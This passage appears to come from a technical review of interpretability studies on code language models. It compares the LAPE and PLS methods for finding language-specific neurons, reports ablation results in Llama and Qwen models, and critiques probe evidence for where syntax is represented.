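When the researchers set one of these neurons to zero, the model's predictions got worse in that neuron's language and changed little on other text. The effect varied greatly between models. Removing a single neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest.

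Many of the code neurons were inactive in comments. They might be state units that track whether a comment is open, or they might respond to text that looks like code, since most comments don't look like code. Commented-out code such as `// return x` would help distinguish these explanations, because a neuron that tracks comments should be inactive on it, while one that responds to code-like text should be active.

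The probes were least accurate on HTML and XML. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues suggest this is because these files contain a lot of plain text.

Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* that lower feed-forward layers capture syntax and higher ones capture meaning. They studied two 2.7-billion-parameter code models, CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, and collected the 50 pieces of code that most strongly activated each neuron. By syntax they mostly meant keywords and short sequences of tokens. They labelled one neuron in layer 7 "Keyword assert", but their examples are method names such as `assertEqual`, not Python's `assert` statement. They labelled another as a neuron for array slicing, as in `weights[:, 1:]`, but noted that it might respond only to the colon.

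They also removed neurons whose top examples included `np.`, the usual prefix for the NumPy library. CodeGen's accuracy on the token after `np.` fell from 61 to 41 percent, while its accuracy on other code fell from 62 to 58 percent. This suggests that the neurons help the model predict the names of NumPy functions, but it provides little evidence about syntax.

### Choosing neurons by activity or by effect

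Later studies compared neurons across languages using one of two scores. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, developed the first, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), for natural languages. For each neuron and language L, it starts from:

p(L) = share of tokens in L on which the activation is above zero

q(L) = p(L) / sum of p over all languages

LAPE = −sum of q(L) × ln q(L)

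LAPE is low if a neuron is active mainly in one language and high if it is equally active in all of them. Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | p in Go | p in Java | p in C# | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

For neuron A, the q's are 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071, so its score is 0.51. Tang and colleagues keep the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest scores. A selected neuron can belong to more than one language, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. In Llama 2, Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

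A neuron with p's of 0.06, 0.005 and 0.005 would have the same LAPE as neuron A, although it is hardly ever active. The method therefore also requires p to be high in at least one language, typically above 0.5. A neuron that was active only on closing tags, and on every one of them, would fail this requirement unless closing tags made up more than half of the tokens in HTML files. The method finds neurons that are active through much of a language's text, but misses those that detect rarer structures.

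Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, introduced the second score, which they call Programming Language Specialization (PLS). It uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's loss changes when the activation changes slightly:

PLS(L) = average over code samples in L of |activation| × |gradient of the loss|

If the loss changed linearly with an activation, setting that activation to zero would change the loss by the activation times the gradient. PLS therefore estimates how much ablating a unit would change the loss. Because PLS uses absolute values, a unit whose removal would improve the predictions can score as highly as one whose removal would harm them.

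Suppose neurons A and C have these values throughout each language:

| | Neuron A | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in Go | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient in Go | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| PLS for Go | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| Activation in Java | 0.2 | 1 |
| Gradient in Java | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| PLS for Java | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Yin and colleagues first discard units whose score is low in every language. A cut-off of 0.01 removes neuron A, because changing it would hardly affect the loss. A remaining unit counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other. Neuron C counts as specific to Go because its score of 0.06 there is three times its score of 0.02 in the other language, even though it is equally active in both. LAPE would rank neuron A above neuron C. Finally, the researchers keep only the top 1 percent of units, ranked by each unit's highest score in any language.

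### Eleven languages in two Llama models

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied LAPE to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used English Wikipedia and code in C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, with up to 50,000 articles or files per language. By default, LAPE selects different numbers of neurons for different languages, so they selected an equal number for each, 400 in the main test.

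Most of the selected neurons were in the first five layers, with a smaller group around layers 18 to 22. Neurons selected for only one programming language were mostly in the last three layers. These could be output units that promote that language's vocabulary, since they are in layers where the model's next-token prediction is nearly complete.

To test the neurons, Kargaran and colleagues set them to zero and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. In Llama 3.1, removing a language's neurons generally raised perplexity more in that language than in the others. For most languages, this gap grew as the researchers removed more neurons. The gap was smaller for Java, C#, C++ and HTML, so the neurons selected for these four seem to be shared more with other languages.

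The researchers have some evidence about why this happens for Java and C#. They took 581 code snippets, each available in seven languages, and checked how often the model's internal vector for a snippet was closer to its translation's vector than to any other snippet's. C# matched the other languages best overall, with Java and the other C-like languages close behind. If a model represents Java and C# code similarly, few neurons will respond to only one of them.

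The snippets had no HTML versions, so this test can't explain the result for HTML. One possible reason is that web pages mix tags with JavaScript, style rules and ordinary English, and PHP files often contain HTML. A neuron active through most of an HTML file would then often be active in other files too.

In CodeLlama, the method found a clearly effective set of neurons only for English. Removing a language's set of more than about 12,500 neurons sometimes harmed other languages more than that language. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's extra training on code led its programming languages to share more neurons, but they say this needs testing on other models.

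### Removing the neurons for Go

Yin and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in five languages: C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They set the selected units to zero and had the models write programs for HumanEval-X, which has 164 problems in each language. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's three attempts passed all the tests. For comparison, they also set the same number of random units to zero.

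They call all these units neurons, but they count about 1.5 million in Llama 3.1, more than three times its number of feed-forward neurons. Their count includes units in the attention layers and probably several kinds of unit in each feed-forward layer. Some of the results for Llama 3.1 were:

| Removed units | Number | Language tested | Before | After removing chosen units | After removing random units |
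|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 315 | Go | 34.76% | 4.27% | 32.93% |
| Go | 315 | Python | 46.34% | 44.51% | 48.17% |
| Python | 4,656 | Python | 46.34% | 7.93% | 37.80% |
| Python | 4,656 | JavaScript | 40.85% | 9.15% | 37.20% |
| C++ | 2,290 | C++ | 47.56% | 6.71% | 31.10% |
| C++ | 2,290 | Java | 49.39% | 31.71% | 42.07% |
| C++ | 2,290 | JavaScript | 40.85% | 31.10% | 25.00% |

The Go result is the clearest. Removing 0.023 percent of the units reduced the number of solved Go problems from 57 to 7, while removing random units reduced it to 54. The number of solved Python problems fell from 76 to 73, but such a small change means little on this benchmark, since removing 315 random units raised the number of solved Java problems from 81 to 88.

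The Python units are much less specific. Removing them from Llama 3.1 lowered its JavaScript score by 77.6 percent, from 67 solved problems to 15, while removing random units left it at 61. Many of the Python units in Llama 3.1 therefore seem to matter for both languages. In Qwen, removing the Python units lowered the JavaScript score by only 1.2 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for random units, so the overlap doesn't hold across models.

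Some other results also look weaker when compared with the random controls. Removing the C++ units from Llama 3.1 lowered its Go score by 28.1 percent, but removing random units lowered it by 29.8 percent, so there is no sign of a special link between the two languages. In Qwen, removing the 9,400 Python units reduced the number of solved Python problems from 126 to 72, but removing random units also reduced it to 90.

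Random removal is an unreliable baseline. In Llama 3.1, removing 2,290 random units reduced the number of solved C++ problems from 78 to 51, but removing 4,656 reduced it only to 60. The damage probably depends on whether the random set includes a few very important units. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reduced this problem by excluding the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest average activation from both the chosen and the random sets. The published table has only one random score per comparison. Repeating the removal with several random sets would show how much the baseline varies.

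The method also builds in some selectivity, because PLS estimates the effect of ablation and the selection favours units with a larger effect in one language. But the score is calculated on existing code, while the test has the model write new programs, so the Go result was not guaranteed.

The drop in solved problems doesn't show what went wrong in the code. Go's compiler rejects programs with unused variables or imports, for example, so one repeated mistake could make nearly every program fail. The model might also switch to another language. When Tang and colleagues removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese from Llama 2, it answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. Sorting the failed Go programs by their first compiler error would show whether the removed units had helped with brackets, keywords or something else.

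### Does LAPE work for code?

Yin and colleagues also tried LAPE on Llama 3.1, with poor results. Removing the 1,260 Go units it identified lowered the Go score by only 2.6 percent, and removing the JavaScript units raised the JavaScript score by 15.2 percent. They argue that LAPE is unsuitable for programming languages because these languages share names, operators and constructs such as `for` and `while`.

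Kargaran and colleagues had found that LAPE worked for most languages in the same model. The two studies used different measures and selected different numbers of neurons. Perplexity can rise when the model becomes slightly less confident in every token, even if the model still ranks the right token first and the finished program works. LAPE may therefore find neurons that affect predictions in one language without finding those the model needs to write working code.

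There is a similar dispute about natural languages. Tang and colleagues found that removing a language's LAPE neurons mainly raised perplexity in that language. But according to Armstrong and colleagues, Le and Li (2026) measured almost no language-specific effect when they intervened on such neurons.

### Where is the syntax?

Yin and colleagues also used a probe to look for syntax. They parsed each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, and matched every token to a type of node, such as a function definition or a `for` statement. They trained a linear classifier for each layer to predict each token's node type from the model's vector at that token.

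The probe was most accurate in the earliest layers. Its accuracy fell to a minimum around layer 9 of 32 in Llama 3.1 and layer 36 of 64 in Qwen, then rose again towards the output. The researchers conclude that early layers process syntax, middle layers represent what a program does, and late layers restore the syntax needed to write code. As evidence for the role of the middle layers, they found that these layers had similar vectors for the same program in different languages, and for versions of a program with different variable names.

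High accuracy in early layers is weak evidence of parsing, because a node's type can often be predicted from the token alone. The word `for` usually belongs to a `for` statement, and `+` usually belongs to an arithmetic expression. In the first layers, the vector still mostly encodes the current token, so a probe could do well without any information about the code's structure. As later layers add other information, the token's identity may become harder to read.

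Ambiguous tokens would make a better test. In Python, `in` belongs to a loop in `for x in xs:` but to a comparison in `if x in xs:`. If accuracy on such tokens were also highest in the first layers, that would be much stronger evidence of early parsing. Even then, the probe would show only which kind of construct a token belongs to, not how many blocks are open or which bracket matches which.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, separated keywords from their structural roles more directly. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, Wilam wrote one set of prompts that used the construct and another that had its keyword in a string, a comment or a variable name. The measurements are of entries in each feed-forward layer's output, which are units but not neurons in the sense used here. Let A be the units active on every prompt with the construct, and B the units active on every prompt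 with only the keyword. Then:

concept fraction = number of units in A but not in B / number of units in A

If 100 units are active for a `for` loop and 93 of them are also active for the bare word, the fraction active only for the loop is 0.07. For Python, this fraction averaged 0.074 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.097 in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, so more than 90 percent of the units that responded to a typical Python construct also responded to its keyword elsewhere. For Rust, the averages were 0.215 and 0.201. Wilam attributes the difference to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes its keywords less ambiguous.

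The fraction was highest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen, but at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. This makes it doubtful that syntax is generally found in early layers, although Wilam measured something different from Yin and colleagues. A layer can contain a lot of information about node types even if few of its units distinguish a construct from its keyword.

### What language neurons can say about structure

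A neuron can be specific to a language for reasons unrelated to nesting. The standard Go formatter indents with tabs, while Python code usually has four spaces per level, so a neuron that responds to recent tabs could look like a Go neuron. The comment mark `#` distinguishes Python from Java, and `func` distinguishes Go from both. A neuron might add up several such clues and stay active through the rest of the file.

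Such surface clues can also strongly affect which neurons are selected for a natural language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote Hindi text in the Latin alphabet and applied LAPE again. The method selected almost entirely different neurons, though the words and grammar were the same. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, more than 70 percent of the units selected for either the original or the shuffled text were often selected for both. These units therefore seem to depend more on a language's script than on its word order.

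The same two experiments would be informative for code. Shuffling the tokens of a Go file would destroy its nesting but keep its keywords, comment marks and tabs. If a Go neuron stayed as active as before, it could hardly be tracking open blocks. Replacing the tabs with spaces would change the code's appearance but not its structure.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect neurons that respond to surface form. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they calculated how each neuron's average activation was divided among English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons had more than 60 percent of their activation in one of the four. When they compared four groups of school and university subjects, such as biomedical and quantitative ones, no neuron passed 60 percent, although a probe could tell the groups apart more than 85 percent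 of the time. They conclude that neurons specialise where the training texts consist of different tokens. This is an interpretation, since they did not vary the training data, but it fits the results for Java and C#, which share much of their vocabulary.

In the same study, removing the 2 percent of neurons most specific to code also lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. The problems are in English, so a failure to handle brackets or indentation in the input can't fully explain the loss. Some of these neurons may help with numbers or step-by-step calculation, which are common in code.

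Language scores are poorly suited to finding units that track code structure because they average over whole texts, which hides changes in nesting from line to line. A unit that tracked nesting depth equally well in Go, Java and C# would also have similar averages in all three, so LAPE would exclude it as unspecific. PLS would usually exclude it too, unless the model relied on it much more in one language.

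Units that matter in every language are therefore more promising candidates for responding to code structure. Yin and colleagues identified 12,087 such units in Llama 3.1, and removing them reduced the score to zero in all five languages. But removing the same number of random units lowered the score by 54 to 77 percent, and a model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero. A more specific test would remove these units in smaller groups and check whether removing any group made the model close the wrong bracket or choose the wrong indent without affecting its other predictions.
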